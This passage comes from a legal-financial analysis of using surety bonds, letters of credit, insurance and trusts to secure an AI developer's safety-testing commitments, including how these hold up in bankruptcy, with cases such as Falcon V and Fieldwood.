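### When a surety can refuse to pay

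A surety's investigation of the default delays payment, and sureties reject claims that they think have no merit, according to Norton Rose Fulbright.

Suppose the developer releases a model before the evaluator has delivered its report. A bank that received the evaluator's certificate would have to pay, but a surety can generally raise any defense that the developer has under the agreement. It could dispute that the model exceeded the computing threshold, or argue that the institute delayed the tests or that the $200 million is an unenforceable penalty. It has a strong incentive to do so if the developer can no longer repay it.

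The surety may also escape some or all of its liability if the developer and the institute change the commitment without the surety's consent in a way that makes a loss more likely. Developers often revise their safety policies, so the bond should state which amendments the surety accepts in advance.

A surety can't refuse to pay because the developer is insolvent, since that is the risk it agreed to take. It generally can't refuse because the developer lied to get the bond either, unless the beneficiary knew about the lie.

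### On-demand bonds

The parties can remove most of the surety's defenses with an on-demand bond, which requires the surety to pay when the beneficiary demands payment in the agreed form. English courts have compared these bonds to letters of credit, and the issuer will find it very difficult to resist payment except in cases of fraud, according to Watson Farley & Williams. The courts look at a bond's terms rather than its name, so they may treat an "on-demand" bond that pays only on proof of default as an ordinary guarantee.

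An English judge quoted by Fenwick Elliott recognized one other exception, which applies when the underlying contract clearly bars the demand. A developer would have to positively establish that the contract does so, and an arguable case would not be enough.

American sureties sometimes accept similar terms. In *Zurich American Insurance Company, et al. vs. Apache Corporation* (2024), the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas quoted two bonds for the oil producer Fieldwood Energy. The sureties had agreed to treat a demand as "conclusive proof" that the money was due and waived all defenses and counterclaims. They had to pay even if they couldn't recover anything from Fieldwood.

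Sureties may still allege fraud by the beneficiary. After Enron collapsed, its sureties refused to pay JP Morgan Chase about $1.1 billion on bonds that guaranteed Enron's deliveries of oil and gas. They claimed that the delivery contracts disguised loans from the bank's predecessor. In 2002 a New York federal judge declined to order payment without a trial, according to the ICC. A testing institute is unlikely to face such an accusation, but it should tell the surety about all its dealings with the developer before the surety signs.

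For safety collateral, the bond could require the same evaluator's certificate that a letter of credit would. The surety would then have the same limited role as a bank, and it would probably charge more or ask for more cash upfront.

### What the developer's bankruptcy changes

The automatic stay protects the developer and its property, so the beneficiary can normally still collect from the surety. If the bankruptcy court discharges the developer's debts, section 524(e) of the Bankruptcy Code leaves the surety's liability in place.

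The surety is in a much worse position because, as Stover and Bachrach explain, the stay binds it like any other creditor. Its right to reimbursement may also be worth nothing. Under section 502(e)(1)(B), the court disallows a surety's claim for reimbursement while the claim is contingent, meaning the surety has not yet paid. This rule prevents the surety and the beneficiary from both claiming for the same debt. If the developer files before any breach, the surety may therefore have to rely entirely on collateral it already holds.

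#### Falcon V

The surety may also lose its right to ask for more collateral. Falcon V, a Louisiana oil and gas company, had four Argonaut Insurance bonds worth $10.575 million, which mainly secured its duty to plug old wells. It filed for chapter 11 in May 2019. The bankruptcy court let it continue the bond program after it argued that paying the premiums was necessary to preserve the estate, according to Phelps Dunbar (2020). That October, the court confirmed a plan under which the reorganized company assumed its executory contracts, roughly those that both sides still have to perform.

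Argonaut had $3.2 million of security. In February 2020 it demanded another $7.3 million, enough to cover the bonds in full. Falcon V refused, saying the plan had discharged Argonaut's claims. If Falcon V had assumed the bond program, it would have had to keep its promise to provide collateral.

The Fifth Circuit ruled for Falcon V in *In the Matter of Falcon V, L.L.C* (Higginson, 2022). Under the test that most federal appeals courts use, a contract is executory only if both sides still have duties to perform and a serious failure by either would excuse the other. Argonaut's bonds were irrevocable and remained in force even if Falcon V stopped paying premiums. Nothing Falcon V did could excuse Argonaut from paying the beneficiaries, so the program was not executory and Falcon V had not assumed it. Argonaut also argued that the program had passed through the bankruptcy unaffected, but the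 court held that only an executory contract can.

Argonaut therefore remained liable for the full $10.575 million with only $3.2 million of security. The bankruptcy court had disallowed the rest of its claim. This result is good for a beneficiary, and a safety bond should copy the two terms that produced it. The bond should be irrevocable and should say that unpaid premiums do not affect the surety's liability.

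The law isn't entirely settled. The Sixth and Eleventh Circuits have favored a test based on whether assuming or rejecting the contract would benefit the estate, and the Fifth Circuit left open whether to use it in later cases with several parties. The debtor and its sureties can also agree to keep an indemnity agreement in effect, as they did in the Lighthouse case, where the sureties promised not to enforce it unless there was a material default.

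#### Cancellation and new bonds

A surety that can cancel a bond on notice will probably try to do so when the developer gets into trouble. After a filing, the developer can argue that cancellation violates the stay, but the beneficiary shouldn't have to depend on that argument. The bond should last as long as the commitment, or let the beneficiary demand the full sum if the surety gives notice and no acceptable replacement arrives. The money could then go into a trust, as with a letter of credit that the bank declines to renew.

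A bankrupt developer probably can't force a surety to write new bonds. As a second reason for his decision, the bankruptcy judge in Falcon V found that a bond program is a "financial accommodation," which section 365(c)(2) prevents a debtor from assuming. The Fifth Circuit did not decide that point. A safety agreement that requires a new bond for each new model could therefore leave the later models without one. Obtaining a single bond at the start to cover every model is safer.

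### Fieldwood Energy and Apache

Fieldwood Energy's second bankruptcy tested surety bonds on a much larger scale. In 2013 Fieldwood bought offshore oil and gas properties from Apache and agreed to pay for dismantling them. Apache could still be liable to the government if Fieldwood failed to do the work, so it demanded security.

By 2018 Apache had about $498 million in letters of credit and surety bonds. Deutsche Bank had issued $350 million in letters of credit, which Zurich and another insurer, HCCI, had promised to reimburse if Fieldwood couldn't. Everest and Philadelphia Indemnity had issued surety bonds of $75 million and $73 million directly to Apache.

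Fieldwood filed for chapter 11 in August 2020, and its four sureties opposed the reorganization plan. They argued that the company would not have enough cash to dismantle the properties, so Apache would inevitably draw on the bonds. Some also wrote to Apache that they no longer had to honor the bonds. The sureties settled before the court confirmed the plan in June 2021. They withdrew their objections and gave up every defense that existed when the plan took effect in August 2021. In return, they would receive premiums until Apache's first draw.

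The sureties' prediction proved correct in April 2022, when the company that had taken over the properties told federal regulators that it could not fund some of the work. Apache began to draw on its security, and on 21 June 2023 the sureties sued in a Texas state court to escape their obligations. The state court refused to block the payments while the case continued. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas then held that the lawsuit was void because it violated the confirmed plan. In September 2024 the bankruptcy court refused to reconsider and ordered the sureties to pay Apache's legal fees.

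By the end of 2025, Apache expected only another $40 million from its remaining security, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in the annual report of its parent company, APA. This suggests it had collected most of the rest. But Apache won in the bankruptcy court because the sureties had settled, so the case is weaker evidence that on-demand wording alone would have been enough.

The security was also far too small. Even a bond that pays promptly leaves a shortfall if the parties set the penal sum too low. Apache estimated that it might still have to pay between $0.9 billion and $1.2 billion to dismantle these and other properties it had sold.

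#### What the sureties lost

A surety that pays the beneficiary normally takes over the beneficiary's rights against the debtor (subrogation). These rights can be valuable if the beneficiary had a lien or could recover from someone else. Fieldwood's plan transferred assets free of the sureties' subrogation rights, and in February 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that it was too late to undo this, according to Chaplain's *Swiss Re v. Fieldwood Energy*. A year earlier, lawyers for several sureties had warned a lower court that "bonds will be hard to come by" if the plan stood, as Law360's *North American Specialty Insurance Company* reported.

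Sureties lost another possible source of repayment in August 2025, when the Fifth Circuit ruled against Lexon, the insurer whose letters of credit had failed along with First NBC Bank. The court held that Lexon could not make the former leaseholders of offshore properties reimburse it for what it had paid on the bonds (Liskow & Lewis, 2025, *Fifth Circuit Affirms Surety Cannot Recover from Former Offshore Lessees*). Lexon petitioned the Supreme Court in 2026. Sureties will want more cash up front when it is harder to recover money after paying.

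### Collateral calls on weakening companies

Fieldwood faced such a demand before its bankruptcy. Aspen American Insurance asked for $19.2 million in collateral for bonds it had issued about two years earlier, and sued on 11 June 2020, alleging that Fieldwood had not provided it. The rating agency Fitch had cut Fieldwood's rating in May and called its liquidity "tenuous", according to Offshore Engineer's *Offshore Oil Producer Fieldwood Energy Sued over $19.2M Bond Collateral* (2020). Fieldwood filed for bankruptcy less than eight weeks after the lawsuit. A claim of that size could hardly have caused the collapse by itself, but it came when Fieldwood was already short of cash.

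W&T Offshore faced much larger demands in 2024, even though it was not bankrupt. The company said it had paid all its negotiated premiums and that its finances had not materially changed.

| Surety | Bonds issued | Cash demanded | Legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endurance and Lexon | $55.0 million, of which regulators had since canceled $13.1 million | $55.0 million | W&T sued on 14 August 2024; the sureties countersued on 9 October |
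| U.S. Specialty | $111.0 million | $23.0 million | Sued W&T on 21 October |
| Pennsylvania Insurance | $11.3 million | $11.3 million | Sued W&T on 8 November |
| U.S. Fire | $93.5 million | $93.5 million | Sued W&T on 8 November |
| Philadelphia Indemnity | Not disclosed | $71.0 million | None by March 2025 |

W&T put the total at $254.7 million, or 55 percent of all its bonds. It argued that satisfying one surety would conflict with the demands of others and might prompt them to ask for more. It also accused the sureties of violating antitrust law. Its chief executive called the demands an "existential threat" to independent producers, according to Offshore, a trade magazine.

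The demands largely failed. In June 2025, two of the largest sureties withdrew theirs and agreed that until the end of 2026 they would not raise premiums or, except in limited circumstances, ask for collateral (W&T Offshore, 2025, *W&T Announces Settlement Agreement with Majority of Surety Providers*). Later that month, a magistrate judge recommended rejecting two other sureties' demand that W&T immediately provide more than $100 million, because they had not shown they would suffer irreparable harm without it (W&T Offshore, 2025, *W&T Announces Positive Court Finding Regarding Remaining Surety Provider Claims*). Both accounts come from W&T. In March 2026, a district judge approved a magistrate's report and held that two insurers were not entitled to about $105 million, according to Law360's *W&T Offshore, Inc. et al v. Endurance Assurance Corporation et al*. The ruling probably concerned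 immediate relief rather than the sureties' final rights.

#### Why sureties ask when they do

A surety has good reason to ask for cash collateral while the developer still has cash. If the surety issues a bond for B, holds collateral C, and expects to recover a fraction r of the remaining loss from the developer's estate, its expected loss is p · (1 − r) · (B − C), where p is the chance that the developer both breaches its commitment and goes bankrupt.

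Suppose a surety holds $200 million against a $2 billion bond and would recover 20 cents on the dollar for the rest. If p is 1 percent, the expected loss is $14.4 million, which one year's premium of $32 million more than covers. If the developer's finances deteriorate and p rises to 20 percent, the expected loss is $288 million. The surety can't retroactively raise the premium enough to cover that, so it asks for the remaining $1.8 billion in cash. If it waits and the developer files for bankruptcy, the stay would stop it from collecting and, under Falcon V, it might never get the collateral.

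The developer must then find $1.8 billion just as investors and lenders are becoming reluctant. This would be about 16 days of spending at OpenAI's projected burn rate for 2027, but a smaller company might not survive it. Even if the bond stays in force, the demand gives management another reason to bring in revenue by releasing a model early, which the safety collateral should deter.

The best time to deal with this is when the developer buys the bond. The developer could post, say, $500 million immediately if the surety gives up the right to ask for more. The parties could also schedule further payments for fixed dates when the developer expects to have plenty of cash. Tying those payments to the developer's credit rating would bring back the problem. The surety will charge more for these terms because it gives up its main protection against a decline in the developer's finances. Sureties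 may also resist the terms, since Bracewell (2022) concluded after Falcon V that they would need extra protective measures.

As with a letter of credit, a developer that must provide the full sum in cash upfront would usually do better with a trust.

### Why ordinary insurance is a poor substitute

An insurer usually has no right to be repaid by the developer, so the developer would not face the same kind of collateral call. But a liability policy pays nothing for a skipped test that harms nobody, and insurers generally exclude deliberate wrongdoing. Under section 533 of California's Insurance Code, an insurer isn't liable for a loss caused by the policyholder's willful act. A decision to release a model before testing is likely to be deliberate, so the policy could fail in the case the beneficiary cares about most.

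An insurer might still refuse to pay even if the developer didn't intend harm. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout notes that insurers can reject claims when a policyholder breaks the policy's terms, for example through gross negligence or recklessness. An insurer can also often cancel a policy retroactively if the company misrepresented its risks when applying, which is harsh on a beneficiary that had no part in the application.

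Bankruptcy adds a dispute over who owns the insurance money. The policy is generally part of the developer's estate, and proceeds that cover the developer's own losses normally are too. Courts have more often kept liability insurance proceeds out of the estate, since they go to injured people. But in *In re OGA Charters* (2018), the Fifth Circuit held that the proceeds of a bus company's $5 million liability policy belonged to its estate, because the claims from a fatal crash far exceeded the limit. After an AI disaster, a testing institute might therefore have to share a policy's proceeds with thousands of victims.

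The institute could instead buy its own policy against the developer's breach. The policy would cover the developer's deliberate act, and the insurer would owe the money directly to the institute. But the insurer would probably want the developer to reimburse it, which would make the arrangement very similar to a surety bond.

### Whether anyone would write these bonds

Insurers are reluctant to cover large AI risks. Anthropic warned in its 2026 stock market filing that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. IT Masters Mag reported that Anthropic also described the market as new and said it might be unable to get some kinds of coverage on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies have a legal incentive to disclose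 every plausible risk to investors, so the warning doesn't measure how much insurers can afford to cover.

Trout writes that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough coverage and that insurers are reluctant to cover multibillion-dollar lawsuits. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a larger market, but he acknowledges the difficulties. He thinks the lack of past data matters less than how fast the technology changes, because researchers can test AI systems fairly cheaply but the results may soon be out of date.

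A safety bond is a more manageable risk for a surety than the catastrophe in Anthropic's filing. The surety knows the most it can lose, the developer largely controls whether a breach occurs, and the surety expects the developer to repay it. Sureties already do similar business with mining companies. *Reclamation Bonds* (Early, Gorton and colleagues) explains that required bond amounts are always finite, and that an underwriter should look beyond a company's balance sheet to its operations and its record of following the rules. An underwriter for an AI developer could similarly review the developer's cash, compute contracts and record of delivering safety reports on time.

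If the bond covered only a missing report, the surety would need to judge whether the developer would release the model without the report and then be unable to repay the surety, but not how dangerous the model is. Sureties may be unfamiliar with AI, but they routinely assess a similar risk when they judge whether a construction company will run out of money before finishing a building.

The size of the bond is a bigger obstacle. On bonds for the federal government, a surety generally can't take on a single risk of more than 10 percent of its capital and surplus unless it shares the excess with other companies. By that standard, a surety would need $20 billion in capital and surplus to write a $2 billion bond alone. Sureties had about $7.8 billion of bonds outstanding for the American coal industry in 2017, according to a government survey that Early and colleagues cite. A group of sureties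 could divide the bond, but the beneficiary should require the others to cover the share of any that fails, because the state funds that protect customers of failed insurers often exclude surety bonds.

Sureties would probably judge the developers much as banks would, so Anthropic would have the best chance of getting a large bond and OpenAI might have to provide substantial collateral. A developer already short of money is unlikely to find a surety without putting up nearly the full sum in cash.

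A sensible first bond would cover the $200 million obligation described earlier and define the breach as a missing test report. At W&T's rate, it would cost about $3.2 million a year. It would deter a large developer only weakly, but it would give sureties some experience with AI commitments before anyone asked them to guarantee billions.

#### Insurers owned by the developers

If outside insurers refuse to provide coverage, Trout expects the largest AI companies to use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parents. A beneficiary should be very wary of a bond from a captive because the developer controls the captive. If the captive's main asset is a loan to the developer, the bond is little better than a self-bond. A captive could provide real protection only if it held enough cash or Treasury debt and an outsider controlled withdrawals, but a trust would be simpler.

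Trout prefers a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that several AI companies would own together. No single company would control it, and each would have reason to watch the others' safety practices. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), he argues that policymakers would probably have to require such coverage and prohibit captives, because developers are unlikely to create a mutual voluntarily.

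Trout proposes a mutual to cover catastrophic harm, but a mutual could also issue safety bonds. Its main weakness as a surety would be that all its members are in the same industry. A slump in AI could push several of them to break their promises at once, and the others might be unable to contribute more. The members would therefore need to pay in enough capital during good years to cover several forfeitures, and the mutual should not invest that money in AI companies or their suppliers.

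## Funding the collateral early enough

Even a well-chosen trust, letter of credit or bond can fail if the developer pays for it too late, because the bankruptcy estate may be able to recover the payment as a preference or a constructive fraudulent transfer.

### What counts as a preference

Under section 547(b) of the Bankruptcy Code, which the U.S. Code's *Preferences* sets out, the estate can recover a transfer of the debtor's property if the transfer:

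1. went to a creditor or benefited one;
2. was for a debt that the debtor already owed, known as an antecedent debt;
3. took place while the debtor was insolvent;
4. took place within 90 days before the filing, or within a year if the creditor was an insider; and
5. gave the creditor more than it would have received in a chapter 7 case without the transfer.

The creditor's motives don't matter, so a beneficiary that acted in good faith may still have to return the money. It would then get its old claim back, but only as an unsecured creditor.

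A testing institute becomes a creditor when it signs the safety agreement, even if the developer never breaks its promise. Surety Today's *Preferences Under the Bankruptcy Code*, a post by lawyers who represent sureties, explains that a potential claim is an antecedent debt, no matter how uncertain.

The Code presumes that the debtor was insolvent throughout the 90 days before the filing. The estate still has the ultimate burden of proof, but the creditor must first produce evidence that the debtor was solvent, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The presumption does not cover the earlier part of the insider year.

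Insiders include the developer's directors, officers, controlling owners and affiliated companies. A captive insurer is therefore an insider, and creditors might argue that an institute whose director sits on the developer's board is one too.

The fifth condition is easy to meet. If unsecured creditors would get 20 cents on the dollar in chapter 7, a beneficiary that collects in full has received five times what it would get there. A beneficiary whose claim is a penalty would probably get nothing in chapter 7.

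#### Defenses

A creditor can keep a transfer if both sides intended it as an exchange for new value and the exchange was in fact substantially simultaneous. The Code defines new value as money, goods, services, new credit or the release of property that the creditor validly held. Replacing one obligation with another doesn't count. This defense suits a bank that lends $2 billion and takes a lien the same day, but a testing institute usually gives the developer nothing of comparable value.

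A creditor can also subtract from the amount it must return any unsecured new value it gave the debtor after the transfer, if the debtor hasn't otherwise paid for it. An institute that received $200 million and then did $20 million of unpaid testing for the developer could try to keep $20 million of the transfer.

The ordinary-course defense protects routine payments on routine debts. In the 1991 case where it summarized the five conditions, the U.S. Supreme Court held that this defense can also cover long-term debts. But the statute protects a transfer "in payment of a debt", and a deposit that only secures a future forfeiture does not yet pay a debt. A developer's first large safety deposit would also not look routine.

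### A filing on 1 July 2028

Suppose a developer files for chapter 11 on 1 July 2028 and has been insolvent since the start of the year. The 90-day period reaches back to 2 April 2028, and the insider period to 1 July 2027.

| What the developer did | Date that counts | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Made the promise and funded a $2 billion trust on 1 May 2028 | 1 May 2028 | Not a preference, because there was no earlier debt, but possibly a fraudulent transfer |
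| Made the promise in September 2026 and posted the first collateral on 1 May 2028 | 1 May 2028 | Preference |
| Made the promise in September 2026 and posted the first collateral on 15 March 2028 | 15 March 2028 | Not a preference unless the beneficiary is an insider |
| Posted $1 billion with the promise in September 2026 and added $1 billion on 27 April 2028, after a credit downgrade | September 2026 for the original deposit, 27 April 2028 for the top-up | The beneficiary keeps the original $1 billion but probably loses the top-up |
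| Pledged an account on 10 January 2028, but the beneficiary got legal control of it only on 20 April | 20 April 2028 | Preference |

The beneficiary might argue that the top-up was not new, because the developer had agreed in 2026 to provide it after a downgrade. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mechanics' & Metals National Bank v. Ernst* (1913) is strong authority against this. One morning, a New York bank lent $400,000 to a stockbroking firm that had already agreed to provide more security whenever the bank required it. A few hours later, the cashier heard rumors that the firm was in trouble and collected securities from its office. Creditors filed a bankruptcy petition against the firm that afternoon. The Court made the bank give up the proceeds, holding that a general promise to give security on demand is worth no more to a creditor than a promise to pay money. The estate can recover a top-up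 more easily under the present Code, which doesn't require proof, as the law did then, that the creditor had reason to expect a preference.

The late control agreement matters because the date of a transfer can depend on when the lien is perfected, meaning made effective against other creditors. For a lien on a bank account, the beneficiary usually perfects by signing a control agreement, under which the bank will follow its instructions. If it does so within 30 days, the transfer keeps its original date. Here the deadline was 9 February but the agreement was not signed until 20 April, so the lien counts as a transfer on that later date, for a debt that was by then three months old. If the beneficiary never perfects, the transfer counts as made immediately before the bankruptcy filing. The Justice Department's *Civil Resource Manual 58 Avoidance Powers* notes that trustees often attack such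 liens under section 544(a) instead, where they have less to prove.

Even a properly perfected lien protects only money that was in the account early enough. Under section 547(e)(3), a transfer isn't made until the debtor has rights in the property. If the developer pledged an almost empty account in 2026 and paid $2 billion into it on 1 May 2028, the estate could treat the $2 billion as a transfer on 1 May.

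Collateral posted early can survive bankruptcy even if nobody has yet made a claim. In the First Circuit's *Adolfo Torrech Nieves v. Maryland Casualty Co* (1967), a surety had taken security for losses it might suffer later. The court held that this was not a preference, because the surety had perfected its interest well before the four-month preference period that applied then.

### Letters of credit and indirect preferences

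A bank pays a letter of credit with its own money, but the developer may have given the bank security to obtain the letter, and giving that security is a transfer of the developer's property.

The leading case is the Fifth Circuit's *In the Matter of Compton Corp* (1987). Compton owed Blue Quail Energy $585,443.85 for oil delivered in March 1982 and missed the payment date in April. On 6 May it persuaded its bank to issue a letter of credit for the debt. Other creditors forced Compton into bankruptcy the next day. In June the bank paid Blue Quail $569,932.03. The bank later recovered the money from Compton's assets because its older lien also covered new credit.

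The court found that Compton had made two transfers at once. It gave the bank a larger secured claim, which the bank could keep because it had provided new value by issuing the letter. It also indirectly benefited Blue Quail, which gave nothing new in return. Compton's unsecured debt to Blue Quail had in effect become secured, leaving less for other creditors. The bank's payment to Blue Quail therefore stood, but Blue Quail had to pay its value to the estate and could not recover the loss from the bank. On rehearing in *Kellogg v. Blue Quail Energy Inc*, the Fifth Circuit sent the case back for findings on how much the bank had actually taken from Compton's assets and how much it had paid Blue Quail.

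In *In Re Air Conditioning Inc. of Stuart* (1987), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida reasoned that the estate could clearly have recovered the new security if the debtor had given it directly to the creditor for the old debt. Going through a bank, the court said, shouldn't produce a better result.

The amount the institute could have to repay depends on how much security the bank takes from the developer. In an earlier case that the Fifth Circuit relied on, a man's sister paid $8,000 toward his overdrafts and took some collateral from him. His bank had to return only as much as the collateral was worth. Suppose a bank issues a $2 billion letter of credit on 20 April 2028 to back the developer's 2026 promise, and takes $500 million of the developer's cash as security. The institute can collect $2 billion but may owe the estate $500 million. If the bank had required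 full cash backing, the institute might owe the full $2 billion. If the bank had taken no security, its unsecured claim would have replaced the institute's, and there would be no preference.

The Fifth Circuit said that a beneficiary is safe if the bank issues the letter when the beneficiary extends new credit. An institute doesn't normally lend the developer anything, so creditors could argue that this protection doesn't apply. If the institute received the letter when the developer made the promise, it can give the simpler answer that the developer did not yet owe it anything.

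Once a letter of credit is properly in place, the beneficiary can usually draw on it within the 90 days before a bankruptcy filing. According to the ICC, a Pennsylvania bankruptcy judge rejected a tenant's attempt to recover a $62,360 draw as a preference.

A safety institute that accepts payment from the developer instead of drawing on its letter of credit may have to return the money. ABF Journal's *Tensions Between Letters of Credit and Bankruptcy Law* describes the Powerine case, in which a creditor had a letter of credit but accepted direct payments from its customer. The customer filed for bankruptcy within 90 days of some of the payments. The Ninth Circuit held in 1995 that those payments could be preferences even though the letter had backed the debt, and by then the letter had expired. If the customer had defaulted, the creditor could have drawn on the letter and kept the money.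 A safety institute should therefore draw on its letter after a breach, even if the developer offers to pay. If it accepts payment, it should keep the letter in force for more than 90 days afterwards, with a right to draw if the developer files for bankruptcy or the estate demands the money back.

### When a surety demands cash

A surety that makes a cash call is a creditor too. Suppose the surety in the earlier example, which held $200 million against a $2 billion bond, demands the remaining $1.8 billion and the developer pays on 10 May 2028. Surety Today's *Potential Situations in Which the Surety May Receive a Direct Preference* describes such a payment as a likely preference, because the collateral secures a bond the surety had already issued. The surety would have a good defense only to the extent that it issued new bonds in reliance on the cash.

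The indemnity agreement probably gave the surety a right to demand the cash. IRMI's *Are Letters of Credit Securing a Surety's Potential Exposure Not as Safe*, a commentary for the insurance industry, leaves open whether such a right changes the answer. The 1913 Supreme Court decision suggests it doesn't.

In the Tenth Circuit case *In re Sunset Sales, Inc* (1999), several sureties lost money because their collateral arrived late. They had issued bonds guaranteeing that a coal company would restore its mines. The company was supposed to provide half the collateral when the sureties issued the bonds and half later, but the first letter of credit arrived almost a year late, according to IRMI. The company backed its letters with certificates of deposit. When it went bankrupt, the sureties drew on the letters and the bank took the certificates. The estate then recovered from the sureties, who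 failed to persuade the courts that they had given new value. The ICC's *1999 LC Case Summaries* (1999) reports that the bank kept its money in a companion appeal.

IRMI also warns that sureties could face the one-year insider period, because Sunset's president had personally guaranteed the company's obligations and so benefited from the payments. That risk is now much smaller because of section 547(i). When a payment made to an outsider between 90 days and a year before the filing benefits an insider, the estate can avoid it only as to the insider.

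A surety's collateral is safer if a third party supplies the cash specifically to fund it. The ICC describes a contractor whose surety wouldn't issue bonds for government projects without a $1.375 million letter of credit. The contractor borrowed that sum and deposited it with the bank that issued the letter. After the contractor filed for bankruptcy, a North Carolina judge held that the estate could not recover the money from the surety, partly because the lender had provided it specifically to obtain new bonds, according to the ICC. An investor could fund an AI developer's collateral in the same way, but the investor should send the money directly to the trustee or bank and state in writing what it is for.

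An irrevocable bond entitles the institute to collect from the surety even if the surety has to return the $1.8 billion. But the rule gives the surety a reason to demand cash more than 90 days before it expects a filing, when the developer might still be able to recover. This is another reason to settle the surety's collateral when it issues the bond.

### Constructive fraudulent transfers

A transfer at signing avoids the preference rules because there is no old debt, but creditors can still object that the developer gave away $2 billion. Section 548 of the Bankruptcy Code allows the estate to cancel a transfer or an obligation from the two years before the filing, without proving bad intent, if the developer received less than "reasonably equivalent value" and was in poor financial condition.

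The estate can often reach further back under state law. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Trustees Power to Avoid Fraudulent Transfers* notes that every state has its own law on fraudulent transfers. Most states allow about four years. For a filing on 1 July 2028, section 548 reaches back to 1 July 2026, and a four-year state law reaches back to 1 July 2024. Some courts have let the estate go back even further by using the federal tax authorities' rights.

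This kind of challenge requires both poor financial condition and inadequate value. A company that remains solvent and well funded after a gift can generally afford to make it. If Anthropic had posted $2 billion just after its stock market listing, its creditors would have struggled to challenge the transfer years later, even if Anthropic had received nothing in return.

#### Separating the promise from the collateral

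Section 548 counts the payment or securing of an existing debt as value. An Oregon bankruptcy court, for example, found that a car-wash owner had received adequate value when payments reduced his own debt. If a developer validly owes the institute a debt, securing it is ordinarily a fair exchange, so the creditors have to attack the promise that created the debt.

The date of the promise therefore matters. Suppose the developer made an enforceable promise in September 2026, when it was healthy, and posted the collateral on 15 March 2028, when it was insolvent. The promise survives because the developer could afford it at the time. The developer received value for the collateral because it secured a valid debt, and the transfer isn't a preference because it happened more than 90 days before the bankruptcy filing. If the developer had also made the promise on 15 March, its creditors could challenge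 both the promise and the collateral.

A promise made while the developer was financially healthy is useful if the parties failed to fund it then, but they shouldn't plan on funding it later, because nobody can be sure the developer will survive another 90 days after the funding. The promise also helps only with the enforceable part of the forfeiture. If a court decides that $1.8 billion of the $2 billion is a penalty the developer never validly owed, the developer received nothing for securing that part.

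The company that posts the collateral should be the one that made the promise. In the Richmond Produce bankruptcy, the company's money had paid for a certificate of deposit securing a $1.5 million letter of credit, which helped someone buy the company's stock. The ICC reports that the estate could undo the transfer because the company hadn't received reasonably equivalent value in return, and that the issuing bank was liable for the transfer. An earlier ruling in *Haley v. Sorani (In Re Richmond Produce Co.)* held that the letter's beneficiary was not the final recipient of the company's money, because the bank had paid with its own money. A bank will therefore want to know whose promise its letter supports. If an AI developer's parent company makes the safety promise and an operating subsidiary posts the cash, the subsidiary should also make the promise and receive a benefit of its own.

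### What a developer receives for a voluntary promise

The refund right reduces the value the developer must receive in exchange for the deposit. In the earlier example, an investor would have paid about $1.1 billion for the right to recover a $2 billion deposit in three years. The developer therefore gave up about $0.9 billion, although creditors might dispute the odds behind that estimate. On the same assumptions, a $200 million deposit would cost the developer about $90 million.

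A company that posts a bond to get a license can easily identify what it received in return. A coal company, for example, can't legally mine without a permit, and the permit requires a bond. The same is true on a small scale of a company that posts $5 million to test autonomous vehicles in California. But a license affects only whether the company received value. Sunset's sureties had issued legally required bonds and still lost their late collateral as a preference.

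A frontier AI developer that posts safety collateral voluntarily would have to point to commercial benefits. Hospitals, banks and governments might buy from a developer that backs its safety promises with money. Investors might accept a lower return because the company is less likely to cause a disaster. If lenders reduced the interest rate on $40 billion of debt by a quarter of a percentage point, the developer would save $100 million a year, more than the estimated cost of posting the $200 million deposit. Courts judge value at the time of the transfer, so a benefit can count even if it later disappears.

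Creditors would reply that a company can claim a better reputation after almost any gift, and that a reputation can't be divided among them. They could cite a Seventh Circuit decision in which a debtor paid to settle a claim and received a release and "credibility and goodwill". The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of Wisconsin describes the decision as holding that this was not a contemporaneous exchange for new value. The decision is a warning, but it doesn't settle the question, because it was a preference case and the Code's definition of new value is narrower than reasonably equivalent value.

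The Third Circuit was more flexible in a 1996 case about a shoe importer that paid a bank large fees for a loan commitment with many conditions. The court accepted that even a chance of a future benefit can have value, but held that the chance of getting this loan was too small to justify the fees. By that reasoning, a general hope of pleasing investors probably wouldn't justify a $2 billion deposit. A financing agreement that releases $10 billion only after the developer posts the collateral would be much better evidence of value.

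The institute can give the developer value by testing models that the developer would otherwise pay someone else to test, since that service has a market price. Under section 548(c), a recipient that acted in good faith can keep what it received to the extent of the value it gave. An institute that did $20 million of testing could therefore keep $20 million even if it lost the rest.

Calling the deposit a charitable gift wouldn't protect it, because Section 548's exception for charitable contributions covers only gifts by natural persons.

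### Testing the developer's finances

Under section 548, creditors that prove inadequate value must also prove one of several kinds of financial weakness. Three could apply to a developer that posts safety collateral.

The balance-sheet test is hard to apply to an AI developer because most of its value is in software, models and expected growth. The price in a recent share sale is useful evidence of that value, but it may assume that investors will keep funding the company. The valuer must also include uncertain debts. The Seventh Circuit held in 1988 that a court should multiply such a debt by the chance that the company will have to pay it. A 10 percent chance of owing $90 billion on rejected compute contracts would therefore add $9 billion to a developer's debts.

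Unreasonably small capital is a more serious issue for a company that burns cash, because a company can be solvent on paper and still be about to run out of money. Courts ask whether the company's forecasts were reasonable and left some room for bad luck. Suppose a developer has $6 billion in cash and burns $500 million a month. Posting $2 billion would cut its runway from 12 months to eight. If its last fundraising took nine months, creditors would have a strong argument that the deposit left it with too little capital. At OpenAI's projected burn rate for 2027, the same deposit would shorten the runway by only about two and a half weeks.

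The third test is whether the company intended or expected to take on debts it couldn't repay on time. A developer whose own forecast showed it missing payments to its cloud supplier next spring would have trouble explaining a large deposit this autumn.

### A funding procedure

The developer should post the collateral when it makes the promise. The easiest way to ensure this is to have the safety agreement take effect only when the trustee confirms that the money has arrived. With a letter of credit or surety bond, the agreement would take effect when the beneficiary receives the signed document. This keeps the promise from becoming an old debt while lawyers finish the paperwork. If the collateral is a pledged account, the beneficiary should also get the control agreement signed before closing.

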